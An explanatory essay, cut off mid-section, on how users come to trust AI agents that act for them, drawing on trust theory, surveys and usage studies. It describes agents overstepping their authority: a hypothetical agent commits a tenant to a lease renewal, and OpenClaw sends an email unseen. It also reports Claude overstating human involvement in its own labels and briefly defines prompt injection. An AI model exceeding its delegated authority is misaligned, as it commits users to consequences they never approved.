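# How Users Come to Trust AI Agents That Act for Them, and What Comparisons with Spam Filters and Robotaxis Show

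## What it means to trust software that acts for you

An AI agent is an AI system that can use tools to take actions, such as sending email, running code or paying for things, as well as produce text. Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, defines an agent in *Trustworthy agents* as a model that "directs its own processes and tool use", meaning that the user states a goal and the system chooses the steps. Whether people will come to trust such systems is a separate question from whether they would be right to. People often answer both by comparing agents with spam filters and robotaxis. They argue that users once doubted software could sort their email or drive them across a city, and that these doubts faded as the software built up a record.

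Suppose a tenant gives an AI agent access to her email, her calendar and a stored payment card. Her landlord has written to ask when a plumber can come in and to say that the rent will rise by £80 a month if she renews the lease. Her airline has cancelled her Friday flight. She tells the agent to reply to the landlord and find another flight on Friday, then goes into a meeting.

She has delegated two tasks to the agent, which means she has handed them over together with the authority to carry them out. Her trust is her attitude that the agent will help her reach her goals when she is exposed to the consequences if it does not. She relies on the agent when she lets it act. The agent's trustworthiness is how far it deserves her trust, regardless of how she feels about it. Her trust is calibrated if it rises and falls with how reliable the agent is on each task, so she might reasonably trust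 it a lot with the flight and only a little with the lease. The lease matters more because agreeing to it is a consequential action, one that is hard or impossible to undo, or that affects other people, money or someone's legal position.

### Trust and reliance

People often rely on things they do not trust, or trust things without relying on them. *Trust in automation* (Lee and See, 2004), a review of research on how people work with automated machinery, explains this using a model from the psychologists Ajzen and Fishbein, in which beliefs shape attitudes, attitudes shape intentions, and intentions lead to behaviour if circumstances allow. Trust is an attitude and reliance is a behaviour, so other factors also affect whether people rely on something. The tenant may doubt the agent and use it anyway because her meeting starts in two minutes. Or she may trust it completely and still rebook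 the flight herself, because explaining which airports she will accept would take longer.

Research on AI also finds a gap between the trust people report and what they do. *Principles for understanding trust in artificial intelligence* (Everett, Claessens and colleagues, 2026) describes many situations in which people say they trust a system but then don't use it. It also cites a cross-cultural study in which people said they trusted AI moral advisers less than human ones, yet changed their judgements about as much on the advice of either. The number of people who use a system therefore doesn't show how many trust it, and attitude surveys are a poor guide to what people will hand over to it.

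Some philosophers object to saying that people trust AI systems. As Everett and colleagues summarise the view, real trust is a relation between persons and depends on things like good will, so one can rely on an AI system, as one relies on a chair, but cannot trust it. Everett and colleagues reply that even if this is right, whether people treat AI systems as things they can trust is a separate question, and the evidence suggests that they do. Participants in one study found it natural to say "I trust the AI" but not "I trust the moon". Anyone who accepts the objection can still ask the practical question of whether the tenant should rely on the agent.

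### Two models of what trust rests on

Much of the later research borrows from a model of trust between people who work together, set out in *An Integrative Model of Organizational Trust* (Mayer, Davis and Schoorman, 1995). The paper defines trust as a willingness "to be vulnerable to the actions of another party", in the expectation that the other will do something that matters to the person trusting, and regardless of whether that person can monitor or control the other. That last condition is directly relevant to agents. A tenant who reads every draft before it goes out needs little trust, but she needs much more if she turns on auto-approve, a setting that lets an agent act without asking the user to confirm each step.

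Mayer and colleagues reviewed more than twenty earlier accounts and settled on three qualities that make someone seem trustworthy. Ability is the set of skills that lets a person get results in a particular domain. Benevolence is how much the person seems to want to do good to whoever trusts them, apart from any profit in it. Integrity means keeping to principles that the trusting person finds acceptable. People also differ in how readily they trust others in general, which matters most before they know anything about the other party.

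The qualities can vary independently, and a serious lack of any of them can undermine trust. Mayer and colleagues describe a possible mentor who has great skill and a spotless reputation but no attachment to the junior employee. The employee might well hesitate to confess a mistake to that mentor. A kind mentor who does not know how the company works could harm the employee's career.

Something similar can happen to the tenant. Say the agent finds her a seat on a flight two hours later at no extra cost. It then writes the landlord a courteous and accurate reply, saying that Thursday morning suits for the plumber and that she is happy to renew at the new rent. The reply is hard to fault, since it deals with both matters the landlord raised. But the tenant had meant to haggle, or perhaps to move out, and the agent has committed her to another year when she had only authorised it to answer a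 letter.

This failure could be one of ability or integrity, and the tenant can't tell which from the sent email. If the agent misjudged what "reply" covered, the fault lies in its ability to understand instructions. *Reckoning with AI Agents*, by Simon, Ross Arguedas and Eggert, summarises a summer 2025 Oxford symposium where participants spoke of "functional hallucinations", in which an agent misreads a request and takes actions nobody intended. If the agent had all the information it needed about the task's limits but exceeded them to finish the job, the failure is closer to one of integrity.

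Some tests now score whether an assistant finishes its task separately from whether it stays within what the user agreed to. Wajo's *Trust and Task Completion in the World of Consumer AI Agents* (2026) describes an evaluation that checked both on the same runs. Wajo's own assistant, Fo, completed 71% of its tasks and scored 94% on what the company calls trust. The ranking deserves little weight, because Wajo was testing its own product and placed two rival systems on its chart by judgement, without measuring them. Keeping the scores separate is still a good idea, because an assistant that refused every errand would never exceed its authority but would be useless. Wajo's "trust rate" measures how trustworthy the assistant's behaviour is, not whether users trust it.

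Lee and See adapted the older model to machines. They define trust as "the attitude that an agent will help achieve an individual's goals" under uncertainty and vulnerability, where "agent" can mean a person or a machine. In place of ability, integrity and benevolence they put performance, process and purpose:

- Performance is what the automation does, now and in the past, including how reliably it does it. For the tenant this is the agent's history of booking the right flights.
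- Process is how the automation works, and whether its methods suit the situation. She would want to know whether the agent checks with her before agreeing to anything in writing.
- Purpose is why its designers built it, and whether she is using it for that. An agent built to earn commission on air fares has a different purpose from one built to find her the cheapest seat.

A system's track record, meaning its observed successes and failures over a known amount of use, is evidence about its performance. Lee and See report from research on trust between people that trust tends to be stable when it has several supports but can be volatile when it has only one. Trust that comes from understanding another's motives is also less fragile than trust that comes from reliable behaviour alone. On this account, a user who trusts an agent only because it has not failed yet may stop trusting it after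 one bad failure.

But Lee and See also describe how people infer one basis for trust from another. Someone who watches a machine perform well for long enough forms a view of how it works and what its makers intended. They cite Zuboff's study of operators adapting to new technology, in which the operators' trust began with trial and error, moved on to an understanding of the system and ended in something like faith. So trust may begin with a record of good performance, even if that record alone is a weak basis for it.

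### Relying too much and relying too little

Raja Parasuraman and Victor Riley, in *Humans and Automation* (1997), named two ways reliance on automation goes wrong. Misuse is relying on automation when one should not, usually by overlooking an assumption on which its safe use depends. Disuse is rejecting automation that would have helped. Lee and See attribute both to poorly calibrated trust. Trusting a system more than its abilities justify (overtrust) leads to misuse, and trusting it less than they justify (distrust) leads to disuse.

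Their examples of misuse come from transport. The pilots of an Airbus A320 trusted the autopilot and did not take over as it crashed the plane. When the navigation system on the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* malfunctioned, the crew let the ship drift off course for 24 hours until it ran aground. Their example of disuse is paper mills where operators rejected automated controllers and so lost much of the benefit. Disuse is less dramatic, which may be why people worry about it less. If the tenant spends an hour on hold to the airline because she won't let a competent agent rebook her, no one records the lost time.

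Lee and See found that the evidence doesn't clearly show that trusting people are more likely to misuse machines. In one experiment by Singh, Molloy and Parasuraman, where the automation's reliability stayed constant, people who scored high on a scale of complacency about automation detected 53.4% of its failures, compared with 18.7% for low scorers. Lee and See tentatively suggest that trusting people may be better at adjusting their trust to the particular machine they are using. Being generally inclined to trust is also different from trusting a particular system with a job it isn't suited to.

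Lee and See argue that trust needs resolution and specificity as well as the right overall level. Resolution is poor when large differences in what a system can do produce only small differences in how far someone trusts it. Specificity is low when a person has a single level of trust for the whole system, although some of its functions work better than others, or work better at some times than at others. If a tenant watches an agent handle thirty flights, concludes that it is "reliable", and then hands it the lease, her trust has low specificity. Mayer and colleagues made much the same point about people when they wrote that "trust is domain specific". In their example, colleagues trust an employee with strong technical skills to do analysis, but would not trust the same employee to make first contact with an important customer. Everett and colleagues say researchers should ask "Trust which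 AI to do what?" instead of "Do people trust AI?"

### Delegating to software before language models

Computer scientists were defining software agents thirty years ago, well before today's chatbots. Simon and colleagues cite a 1995 definition by Wooldridge and Jennings, in which an agent acts on its own, communicates with other agents, responds to its surroundings and pursues goals. By then, Pattie Maes at MIT was building agents that learned to handle a user's email.

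*Delegating to Software Agents* (1997), by Allen Milewski and Steven Lewis, treats using an agent as a form of delegation and draws on research about managers and their staff to see what designers could learn. A manager who delegates has to explain the job, decide how far to trust the person doing it and check the result, and managers often keep work they could have passed on. On this view, a person may decline to use an agent without being afraid of it. Someone who books her own flight because that is quicker than giving instructions is making a sensible choice, and a better record on the agent's part would change it only a little.

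Andrew Patrick, in *Building Trustworthy Software Agents* (2002), separated trust from perceived risk. Trust makes people more willing to use an agent, and perceived risk makes them less willing. Mayer and colleagues had proposed a similar model for trust between people, in which the levels of trust and perceived risk together determine whether someone takes a chance on another person. A company can therefore encourage people to use an agent by giving them reasons to trust it, or by reducing the stakes with a spending cap, a refund or an undo button. If use then goes up, the figures don't show whether the cause was greater trust or lower perceived risk.

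### The argument by analogy

Writing out the steps of the comparison with older technologies makes it easier to judge. Let X be a task such as filtering email or driving passengers.

1. People once hesitated to hand X to software.
2. The software built up a record of success at X.
3. Trust in the software rose because of that record.
4. AI agents resemble the software that does X in the respects that matter.
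5. So, as agents build up a record of their own, people will trust them, or people should trust them.

The last line contains two conclusions, a prediction that people will trust agents and a normative claim that they should, meaning that agents deserve trust.

Published versions of the comparison argue for different conclusions. Amigo, a company that develops AI agents with clinicians overseeing the work, argues that people can gradually step back from supervising agents, just as the robotaxi firm Waymo removed its safety drivers once the cars had proved reliable. This version is normative and fairly careful, since Amigo wants oversight to shrink only when an agent meets thresholds agreed in advance. It also depends on a component called the Judge, which determines whether the agent has succeeded, and Amigo says the scheme works as long as the company can define success correctly. Failure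 is easier to define in road safety, because almost everyone would count a collision as one, whereas somebody has to decide whether a reply to a landlord was good.

Sascha Schubert writes on the blog of the analytics company SAS that self-driving cars earn trust through long testing before they are allowed on public roads. Schubert concludes that agents should face the same scrutiny, and that people should stay in the loop however good the technology becomes. So the comparison Amigo uses to argue for less supervision can also support keeping it.

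*I Trust My Car More Than My AI Agent* (2026), a newsletter post by Pawel Jozefiak, who built an agent and uses it every day, gives a psychological definition: "Trust is repetition plus outcomes you can predict." Jozefiak came to trust a car over some hundred thousand kilometres of driving, without ever deciding to. Mayer and colleagues would have rejected this definition, because they argued that predictability is not enough for trust. Their example was a boss who always punishes the bearer of bad news, so nobody brings any. Similarly, an agent that agreed to whatever a landlord proposed would be predictable, but that would not be a reason to trust it.

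Cunningham (2026), in *The Bottom Left Hand Corner*, does not find self-driving cars an encouraging precedent. Google began its project in 2009, yet by mid-2026 Waymo was running a commercial service in only a handful of American cities. Cunningham argues that trust has lagged behind capability because the consequences of a single failure are so serious. Expense or regulation could equally explain the slow expansion, so the dates alone do not establish that trust was the cause. But they show that premise 3 needs its own evidence, and that a good record does not automatically bring trust.

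The two conclusions also depend on different premises. The prediction depends on premise 3 and on agents resembling the older software in ways that affect how people feel. The normative claim does not depend on premises 1 or 3, because whether people were once nervous about spam filters does not affect how much trust an agent deserves. It depends on premise 2, a resemblance in the ways that affect reliability, and on the usually unstated premise that the agents' own record is long enough, and close enough to the task in hand, for what is at stake. Either conclusion could therefore be true without the other. People might get used to auto-approve and stop looking, while the agent now and then signs them up for things they did not want. Or agents might become very dependable, but a few notorious failures might keep people away. Everett and colleagues think it matters more that AI is trustworthy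 than that people trust it, and they warn researchers not to assume that more trust is better.

Each premise needs different evidence. Surveys and accounts from when the technology was new are useful for premise 1. Premise 2 requires counts of failures relative to the amount of use. For spam filters, these failures include false positives, which are wanted messages that the filter treated as spam. Premise 3 is the hardest to establish because it is a causal claim. Growth in use is not enough to support it, since people may rely on software because it was on by default, reduced the harm a mistake could do, or had no alternative. Better evidence comes from surveys that follow the same people over time and experiments that change only the record people see.

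Premise 4 depends on the tasks. One consideration is how soon a mistake comes to light, whether anyone can reverse it and who bears the loss, so reports of actual failures and legal analysis are relevant. Another is whether outsiders have a reason to interfere, as they do in prompt injection, where someone plants text in a web page, email or file and the agent wrongly treats it as an instruction. A third is the width of the operating domain, the stated conditions in which a system is meant to work and to which its record applies. A robotaxi company can list the streets and weather in which its cars drive. Simon and colleagues report that participants at the Oxford symposium took autonomous driving as proof that narrow, safety-critical autonomy is possible, but described the foundation that many new agents share as comparatively new and fragile. The participants also thought it much harder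 to fix in advance which decisions a general-purpose agent must leave to a person. The unstated premise about the length of the record raises the statistical questions of how many flights an agent would have to rebook without an error before the tenant could estimate the risk of the next one, and whether any number of flights would be much evidence about the lease.

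## What people say they would delegate, and what they do delegate

Most people tell survey researchers that they want an AI agent to ask before it acts, but usage records show that experienced users of one popular agent switch off its requests for permission in more than 40% of their sessions. People often answer such surveys before they have used an agent, and usage records don't show why people let an agent do what it does.

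### Which tasks people would hand over

Between April and July 2026, Wheeler, Rammouz and colleagues surveyed 289 American adults who had already used AI (*What to Delegate, What to Preserve*, 2026). Each person considered nine of 45 tasks, one picked at random from each of nine areas of life. For each task, the researchers asked people to suppose that an AI system could do all of it, and to say how much they would want it to do, from none (0) to all of it (4). This wording sets aside doubts about AI's ability, so the answers are closer to what people would like to delegate than to what they would risk delegating today.

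Travel had the highest average (2.40), just ahead of communication (2.37). Learning (2.26), household management (2.09) and personal finance (2.07) followed, then work (1.96), physical health (1.95) and creative work (1.93). Mental health came last at 1.51, and people wanted AI to do nothing in 32% of answers about it. The other eight areas are within half a point of each other, so people distinguished between them less than the ranking suggests. Personal finance divided people more than its average shows. They wanted to hand over the entire task in 17% of answers, the third-largest share of any area, and none of it in 19%, the second-largest.

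The tasks behind these averages are less consequential than the names of the areas suggest. The communication tasks were drafting messages, translating, summarising conversations, scheduling appointments and dealing with customer service. Someone who would let AI draft a reply to her landlord might not let it send the reply. The finance tasks included tracking a budget and cancelling unused subscriptions, but not moving savings or taking out a loan. The averages are therefore weak evidence of whether people would delegate the most consequential actions.

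Wheeler and colleagues then tested which factors were linked to wanting to delegate, using a statistical model that holds the other measured factors constant. Trust in the AI agent had the strongest link. People who rated their trust one point higher on a five-point scale scored about half a point higher (0.47) on how much of the task AI should do. People also wanted AI to do more if they were happy for it to take the lead in a joint effort (0.20 per point), had used AI for that task before (0.16) or expected to save money (0.07 per point). They wanted it to do less if they worried that life would become less fulfilling (−0.08 per point). Privacy concerns and general attitudes to AI had no measurable link with how much people wanted to delegate.

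That last result fits Lee and See's point about specificity, since delegation was associated with trusting AI to do the particular task rather than with liking AI in general. But the survey can't show that trust causes delegation. Participants answered both questions about the same task within minutes, and wanting to be rid of a chore may make someone think better of an agent that would do it. The finding about past use is also ambiguous, because people may have first tried AI on the tasks they most wanted to hand over. Also, 62% of participants already had a positive attitude to AI, and 88% called themselves at least moderately knowledgeable about it.

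### The wish to keep the last word

People who wanted AI to do at least a little of a task also described in their own words how it should do it. Of 2,156 usable answers, 66% included a request for help or collaboration, 48% included a request for the AI to carry out the task itself, and 26% included both. Wheeler and colleagues describe a preference for "bounded autonomy", in which AI does much of the work and a person keeps authority over important decisions. One participant wanted an agent to find appointment times but "ask for my approval before confirming any appointment".

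However, only 9% of the answers explicitly included a right to review, approve or override what the AI did. People express this wish far more often when surveys ask about it directly. The Collective Intelligence Project's *When AI Acts For You (Or As You)* summarises a dialogue with more than a thousand people, in which about eight in ten preferred AI that asks before acting in high-stakes settings such as handling money, even if that made it slower. Blackbox's *The Delegation Contract* reports a similar figure, 77%, for 1,050 consumers in mainland China, Hong Kong and Taiwan.

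The questions probably explain much of the gap between 9% and nearly 80%. People have little reason to turn down an approval step in a questionnaire, where it takes no effort, but in use it interrupts them every time. Some people may also not mention the condition because they take it for granted. The tenant, for example, never told her agent not to renew the lease, but she would still have been dismayed when it did.

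People also seem more willing to delegate when they can make a final check. In November 2025, Stanford's Deliberative Democracy Lab and a group of companies including Meta, Microsoft and PayPal asked 503 people from the United States and India to deliberate about agents. According to Meta's *2025 Industry-Wide Forum on AI Agents* (2026), participants were cautious about complex medical and financial tasks but more open to autonomy with safeguards such as a requirement for final approval. A right of return may have a similar effect. Retail Dive reported that the marketing firm RTB House found 42% of American millennials would let an agent spend up to $250 if they could return the item within a week, while about a third would without that condition. The right of return lowers perceived risk, which Patrick treated separately from trust.

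Blackbox also asked what people would do after a costly mistake, such as an agent booking a non-refundable hotel for the wrong date. 14% said they would give up the agent, 55% would keep it for tasks that don't involve money, and 31% would carry on as before and treat the mistake as their own. People were guessing how they would behave, but the answer the 55% gave is roughly what calibrated trust would look like.

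YouGov's *One in five American adults under 30* reports that 28% of 1,126 American adults polled in June 2026 said they would definitely or probably let AI negotiate the price of a major purchase without human oversight. The same share would let it answer their calls and messages. Among people who used AI at least daily, 52% would let it negotiate, compared with 8% of those who never used it. A single poll can't show whether the use or the willingness came first.

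The other poll, Rutgers' *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge*, has tracked attitudes over time. It reports that 72% of American adults had used a major AI tool by summer 2026, up from 50% in late 2024. Confidence that AI will act in the public interest barely changed over the same period, ending at 46%. This is some evidence that familiarity doesn't build trust by itself, although such general confidence is very different from trusting an agent to book a flight. Fewer than one in ten would let AI make the final decision on matters like hiring, loans or parole. Institutions make these decisions about people, so the answers don't show what people would delegate on their own behalf.

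### How wording and sponsors change the answer

Estimates of how many people use AI agents vary widely. In autumn 2026, the fraud-prevention company SEON found that 68% of American adults use an AI agent for a personal task at least once a week (Bacudo, 2026, *US consumers embrace AI agents but fear money risk*). A Channel V Media survey of 7,675 people found that 8% of American adults use agentic AI (Rijo, 2026, *40% of Americans would let AI agents act for them*). Many of SEON's respondents presumably counted ordinary chatbots. When Pew Research Center (2026) asked Americans what first came to mind when they thought of AI, almost nobody named agents, so many people answering such surveys probably have to guess what the term means. Even within the Channel V survey, 40% would let agents act for them, while only 18% called agents a good idea.

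Sponsors also choose which answer to put first. Accenture, a consulting firm, surveyed more than 25,000 consumers in 16 countries. TechRadar's *Are we finally starting to trust agents?* led with the finding that 74% would trust an AI agent over their best friend to buy something for them. In the same survey, only 9% would let an agent complete a purchase without their approval. Another 32% would let the agent choose within limits but would make the payment themselves, according to Chain Store Age. These answers are compatible with the first, since someone might think an agent shops better than her friend and still not let either spend her money without her approval.

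EY, which advises companies on adopting AI, paid for its own survey of more than 18,000 people in 23 markets. EY's *As AI moves from advice to authority, who defines its limits?* (2026) stresses that 16% had used AI that acts without human intervention in the past six months, and argues that companies should now ask how quickly acceptance will spread. Its examples of such AI include self-driving cars. The Blackbox survey, commissioned by the identity-verification company Sumsub, emphasises caution instead. It found that 78% of consumers would trust agents more if they came with a "Verified AI Agent" feature. Each sponsor asked about the problem it is in business to solve, though that doesn't mean the figures are false.

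Several other surveys asked about shopping. MediaPost's *Study* (2026) covers one by the agency Croud. The card company Visa sponsored the survey behind its *2026 Global Digital Shopping Index* (2026). The research firm Gartner (2026) surveyed 322 American consumers. Wilson's *Shopping with AI* (2026), written for the polling company Ipsos, reports on 7,954 people in 15 markets who had heard of AI tools. A 2025 YouGov survey asked Americans which retail tasks they would trust AI with. The table puts their answers in order.

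| Survey | What people said | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Croud, in MediaPost | They are open to AI purchasing on their behalf | 69% |
| Visa | They would let an agent search and compare products | 56% |
| Visa | They would let an agent touch their payment credentials | Under 40% |
| Accenture, in Chain Store Age | They would let an agent choose, then pay themselves | 32% |
| Ipsos, in Wilson | They would consider having AI buy items automatically | 24% |
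| YouGov | They would trust AI to act on their behalf | 14% |
| Gartner | They would let AI make the purchase decision, even for household supplies | 11% at most |
| EY | They have used an agent to buy products | 10% |
| Accenture, in TechRadar | They would let an agent complete purchases without approval | 9% |
| Ipsos, in Wilson | They have had AI buy items automatically | 9% |

These surveys covered different countries, and some asked about willingness while others asked about past behaviour. Even so, their results mostly agree when the question makes clear that the agent decides or buys by itself. The share is then close to one in ten, whoever paid for the survey. One exception is a Horizon Media survey, described in Chain Store Age's *Survey*, in which 33% were comfortable letting AI complete a purchase, but some of them may have assumed they would approve the item first.

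Willingness to delegate also varies with age and price. Practical Ecommerce's *Shoppers Want AI Help, Not Control* describes an Ipsos poll of 1,500 American adults in which 27% of Gen Z respondents would let an agent choose and buy a product without approval, compared with 4% of Gen X and younger Boomers. The article also reports that, among 557 people who had already said they would let AI buy things depending on the product or its cost, 48% would allow purchases under $50 without approval.

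People are also much more likely to say they are open to automatic purchasing than to have tried it. In China, 66% of the people Ipsos surveyed had used it or would consider it, but only 21% had used it. In India, the figures were 60% and 24%. In Japan, France, Germany, Canada and the UK, between 16% and 22% were open to the idea and 2% to 4% had tried it.

### What users let a coding agent do

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) is the most detailed public record of what people allow agents to do. The company analysed millions of interactions from late 2025 and early 2026, drawn from Claude Code, its agent for writing software, and from its API, which other companies use to build products on Claude. It could follow whole sessions in Claude Code but could examine only single actions in the API.

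At the time, Claude Code asked for permission before each action unless the user changed the setting. People with fewer than 50 sessions used full auto-approve in about 20% of sessions, and by 750 sessions the rate was over 40%. Experienced users also interrupted more, stopping Claude in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for people with around ten sessions. A turn lasts from when Claude starts work until it finishes, asks something or is stopped. Anthropic interprets the two trends as a change in how people supervise, from checking each step in advance as beginners to letting the agent run and stepping in when it needs redirecting.

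The longest stretches of independent work also grew. Between October 2025 and January 2026, the length exceeded by only one turn in a thousand rose from under 25 minutes to over 45. The rise was smooth, without jumps when new models came out, which suggests that better models were not the only cause. The longest turns became somewhat shorter after mid-January. Anthropic suggests this was partly because the number of users doubled and partly because people returned from holiday projects to more tightly defined work. The median turn stayed at around 45 seconds, so the growth occurred in a very small part of use.

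On the API, Anthropic judged that 0.8% of actions were irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. The share of tasks that include an irreversible action could be much higher, because one task can take many actions. For example, if every task consisted of 124 searches and small edits followed by one email, only 0.8% of actions would be irreversible, but every task would end with something the user could not undo. In a sample of nearly a million actions, 0.8% is about 8,000.

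The study covers only one company's models and mostly programming. People use Claude Code overwhelmingly for programming, and software engineering made up nearly half of the API actions. Programmers can run code to see whether it works and can often restore an earlier version, but the tenant cannot test a letter to her landlord before it goes out. Anthropic acknowledges that trust may develop more slowly in fields like law, medicine and finance, where checking an agent's output takes more effort.

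Claude also judged risk, reversibility and human involvement, because privacy constraints prevented staff from inspecting the underlying data. It classified 73% of API actions as having some human involvement. When Anthropic checked a sample by hand, it found that Claude had sometimes reported human involvement where there was none, so the true share is probably lower.

### Why users stop approving each step

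Anthropic says the gradual rise in auto-approve suggests "a steady accumulation of trust". That is plausible, because users have good reason to check an agent less when they see it succeed more often. Among the company's own staff, Claude Code's success rate on the hardest tasks doubled between August and December, while the average number of human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3. But several other things could explain the rise in auto-approve.

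One explanation is fatigue. Resilient Cyber's *The Human in the Loop Illusion* reports that users accept 93% of permission prompts, and Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports 97%. Most of the commands are probably safe to approve, so a high rate doesn't prove carelessness. Better evidence comes from a test in which paid testers met one clearly dangerous command during a coding session. They blocked about 17% of such commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. If fatigue is the explanation, people who turn on auto-approve are giving up a check that had largely stopped working, and they may not trust the agent any more than before.

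Anthropic published these figures while arguing for fewer prompts, so it had an interest in showing that prompts fail. The testers also weren't working on their own projects, where they might have taken more care. Users do still pay some attention, since they reject 39% of the plans Claude presents for approval. They seem to look harder at plans than at repeated requests to run commands.

Anthropic acknowledges that part of the rise may come from users adjusting the settings to suit them. Everyone began with manual approval, so people who would have preferred auto-approve from the start had to find it first. By summer 2026, 25% of interactive sessions started with permission prompts bypassed. That August, Anthropic changed the default on its individual and team plans so that new sessions no longer prompt the user about each action. Usage figures after that date will be even weaker evidence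 of what people chose.

Cautious users may also have left. People who reach 750 sessions are unlikely to be typical of those who start. The auto-approve figures cover only users who signed up after 19 September 2025, and the study came out on 18 February 2026, so anyone with 750 sessions had averaged about five a day. Suppose 20 of every 100 beginners always use auto-approve and the other 80 never do. If 50 of those 80 quit, and nobody else leaves or changes their habits, then 20 of the remaining 50 users, or 40%, use auto-approve. Departures this lopsided seem unlikely, but a milder imbalance could explain part of the rise.

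Experienced users interrupt more often, which suggests that they haven't stopped watching. This is weaker evidence that they would catch a harmful step. The most common reason for interrupting was to supply missing technical context or corrections (32%), followed by Claude being slow, stuck or excessive (17%). Some of the increase also comes from the change in settings, because users who have turned off approvals can't refuse an action and have to interrupt it instead. Earned trust probably explains some of the move to auto-approve, but the published figures can't show how much. To measure that, a study would need to follow the same users over time, record their settings and ask how much they trust the agent.

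Users who stop approving each step can still control the overall direction. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) estimated that users made about 70% of the decisions about what to do but only 20% of those about how to do it, based on about 400,000 Claude Code sessions from October 2025 to April 2026. This division is close to the bounded autonomy that Wheeler's participants described.

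People who knew more about a task handed over more of the work. A typical prompt from a novice led the agent to take about five actions, and one from an expert about twelve. Experts are better able to notice mistakes, so they may be right to let the agent do more, though they also give more precise instructions. Here too, Claude made the classifications, including each user's expertise rating.

### Whether people let agents complete purchases

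Shopping is a better test than programming of what the general public will delegate, but the data are much poorer. About one person in ten says they have let AI buy something, and some of those purchases may have been scheduled reorders that involved no agent in the sense used here. Sales data can't yet show how often people delegate purchases to agents. PYMNTS's *Retailers See AI Shoppers but Still Can’t Connect Visits to Sales* (2026) describes shops that can detect agents visiting their sites but can't link those visits to purchases. A shopper may have an agent compare products and then buy one somewhere else.

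Purchases that people make after AI sends them to a shop are easier to count. FashionUnited's *7 in 10 US consumers use AI to shop* reports that in March 2025 these visits led to a purchase 38% less often than visits from other sources, and a year later 42% more often. So people increasingly spend money after using AI, but after a referral like this they generally still make the payment themselves. The same article cites a study by Cognizant and Oxford Economics in which 75% of consumers were unwilling to let AI complete high-value purchases by itself.

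Sandle (2026), in *AI shopping agents are reaching retailers, but consumers are reluctant*, argues that the 2026 Black Friday figures suggest it is much harder to persuade people to let AI complete a purchase than to use it to find products and compare prices. In *Consumers want AI to help them shop*, Sandle (2026) reports that European research suggests a similar limit on what people will delegate. Yang and colleagues (2025), in an analysis cited by Anthropic, found that people mostly used agents from Perplexity, which makes an AI web browser, for productivity and learning.

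People may have reasons other than distrust for completing so few purchases. Amazon blocks outside agents from its site, according to PYMNTS's *AI Agents Knock. Retailers Decide How Wide to Open the Door* (2026), so even customers who are willing to send one there cannot. Wilson adds that shopping tools with AI built in are only now becoming widely available. Bad experiences may also put some people off. Chain Store Age reports that Horizon Media's respondents had negative experiences with automated purchases 40% of the time.

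*Who Really Wants an AI Personal Assistant?* (Webster, 2026) reports that consumers hand over control a step at a time, and that experience with AI helps predict who will be ready first. Thirty-one per cent of the people Accenture asked said that one good low-risk purchase, such as reordering household staples, would make them more comfortable moving towards autonomous agents. Chain Store Age reports that they still wanted protections first, including the power to override the agent instantly and a clear remedy if the purchase went wrong.

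## Controlled experiments on trust in AI agents

Usage records can't separate trust from habit, fatigue or the departure of cautious users. Experiments can separate them better because researchers can give everyone the same agent, make it fail at a chosen rate, or have it ask permission in only one group. But the sessions are short, and participants usually have little of their own at stake.

### What lowers trust in an agent

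In *Assistant or Actor?*, Pochampally, An and Chen (2026) had 20 computer science students carry out five tasks with OpenClaw, an open-source agent that runs on the user's computer and can read files, send email and run commands. The students knew chatbots well but had little experience of handing tasks to an agent. After each task they rated the agent from 1 to 5 on several scales, including how well it had done, how much they trusted it and how much they wanted it to ask before acting. The table gives the average ratings and the researchers' description of each task.

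| Task | Stakes | Reversible? | Success | Trust | Wish for approval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Find a tuition deadline in a folder | Low | Yes | 4.80 | 3.90 | 2.85 |
| Write and send an email to a professor | Moderate | No | 3.70 | 3.10 | 4.65 |
| Compare three internship offers | Moderate | Yes | 4.70 | 3.95 | 2.50 |
| Plan a two-day schedule | Low | Yes | 4.30 | 3.85 | 2.55 |
| Check an assignment before submission | High | No | 4.80 | 3.80 | 2.40 |

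Pochampally and colleagues conclude that people calibrate their trust to each task. But the evidence mainly shows a difference between the email task and the other four, for which average trust differs by only 0.15 of a point. The study also didn't vary the agent's reliability, so it can't show that trust was calibrated in the sense of following reliability. It does show some of what Lee and See call specificity, since the students didn't trust the agent equally in everything it did.

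The students disliked that OpenClaw sent the email without showing it to them first. All 20 raised this when asked what had been most confusing or risky about the task, and 18 said they wanted a preview. Pochampally and colleagues call the reaction "delegation regret", the regret people feel when an agent does the work competently but goes beyond what they would have authorised. A milder form appeared in the scheduling task, where eight students were surprised that the agent had saved a file without mentioning it.

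The tenant's regret about her lease fits this definition because she never asked the agent to renew. The students' case fits less clearly, since their task was to have the agent write and send the email. One student admitted telling OpenClaw to send the message but still thought it should have waited for a person to review it. An agent that followed instructions more literally would not have prevented this regret.

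The email also had the lowest success rating, so some of the lost trust may reflect disappointment with what the agent wrote. The researchers report that most students thought the email adequate or good, but comparing trust among only those students would better test whether regret occurs without any complaint about quality.

Pochampally and colleagues suggest that people withdrew trust because the email was irreversible and visible to someone else. Their own table makes irreversibility a doubtful reason, because they also classed the submission check as irreversible and gave it the highest stakes, yet it produced the weakest wish for approval. They explain that the agent only identified the right file, so the student could still check it before submitting. That is reasonable, but it means the "irreversible" label describes something the student might do later. The email was the only task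 in which the agent itself did something that nobody could undo. It was also the only one that involved another person, so the study can't separate the effects of irreversibility, visibility and the awkwardness of writing to a professor.

The paper acknowledges that the experiment can't isolate the cause. All participants also did the tasks in the same order and used a version of OpenClaw that sends emails without a preview. The safest conclusion is that high stakes alone don't make people want an approval step if the agent is only giving advice.

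People may also distrust an agent because it doesn't ask enough about what they want. Shome, Krishnan and Das (2025), in *Why Johnny Can't Use Agents*, watched 31 people use an agent for the first time, either OpenAI's Operator or its rival Manus. One participant complained that the agent planned a trip without asking whether to look for one bed or two. Another did not want to give it a Google password. Participants still liked the agents, with average usability scores between 70 and 91 out of 100 depending on the agent and task. But the researchers had chosen easy tasks, and some of the enthusiasm may have come from novelty.

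### How often an agent should ask

If people object to an agent that sends email they haven't seen, it could be made to ask every time. *Autonomy Reshapes How Personalization Affects Privacy Concerns and Trust in LLM Agents* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tested whether this increases trust. Its 450 American participants first supplied real personal details, including some they would not want the others in a conversation to know. An agent then spoke for them in a simulated group chat, either a work meeting or a family discussion about a trip.

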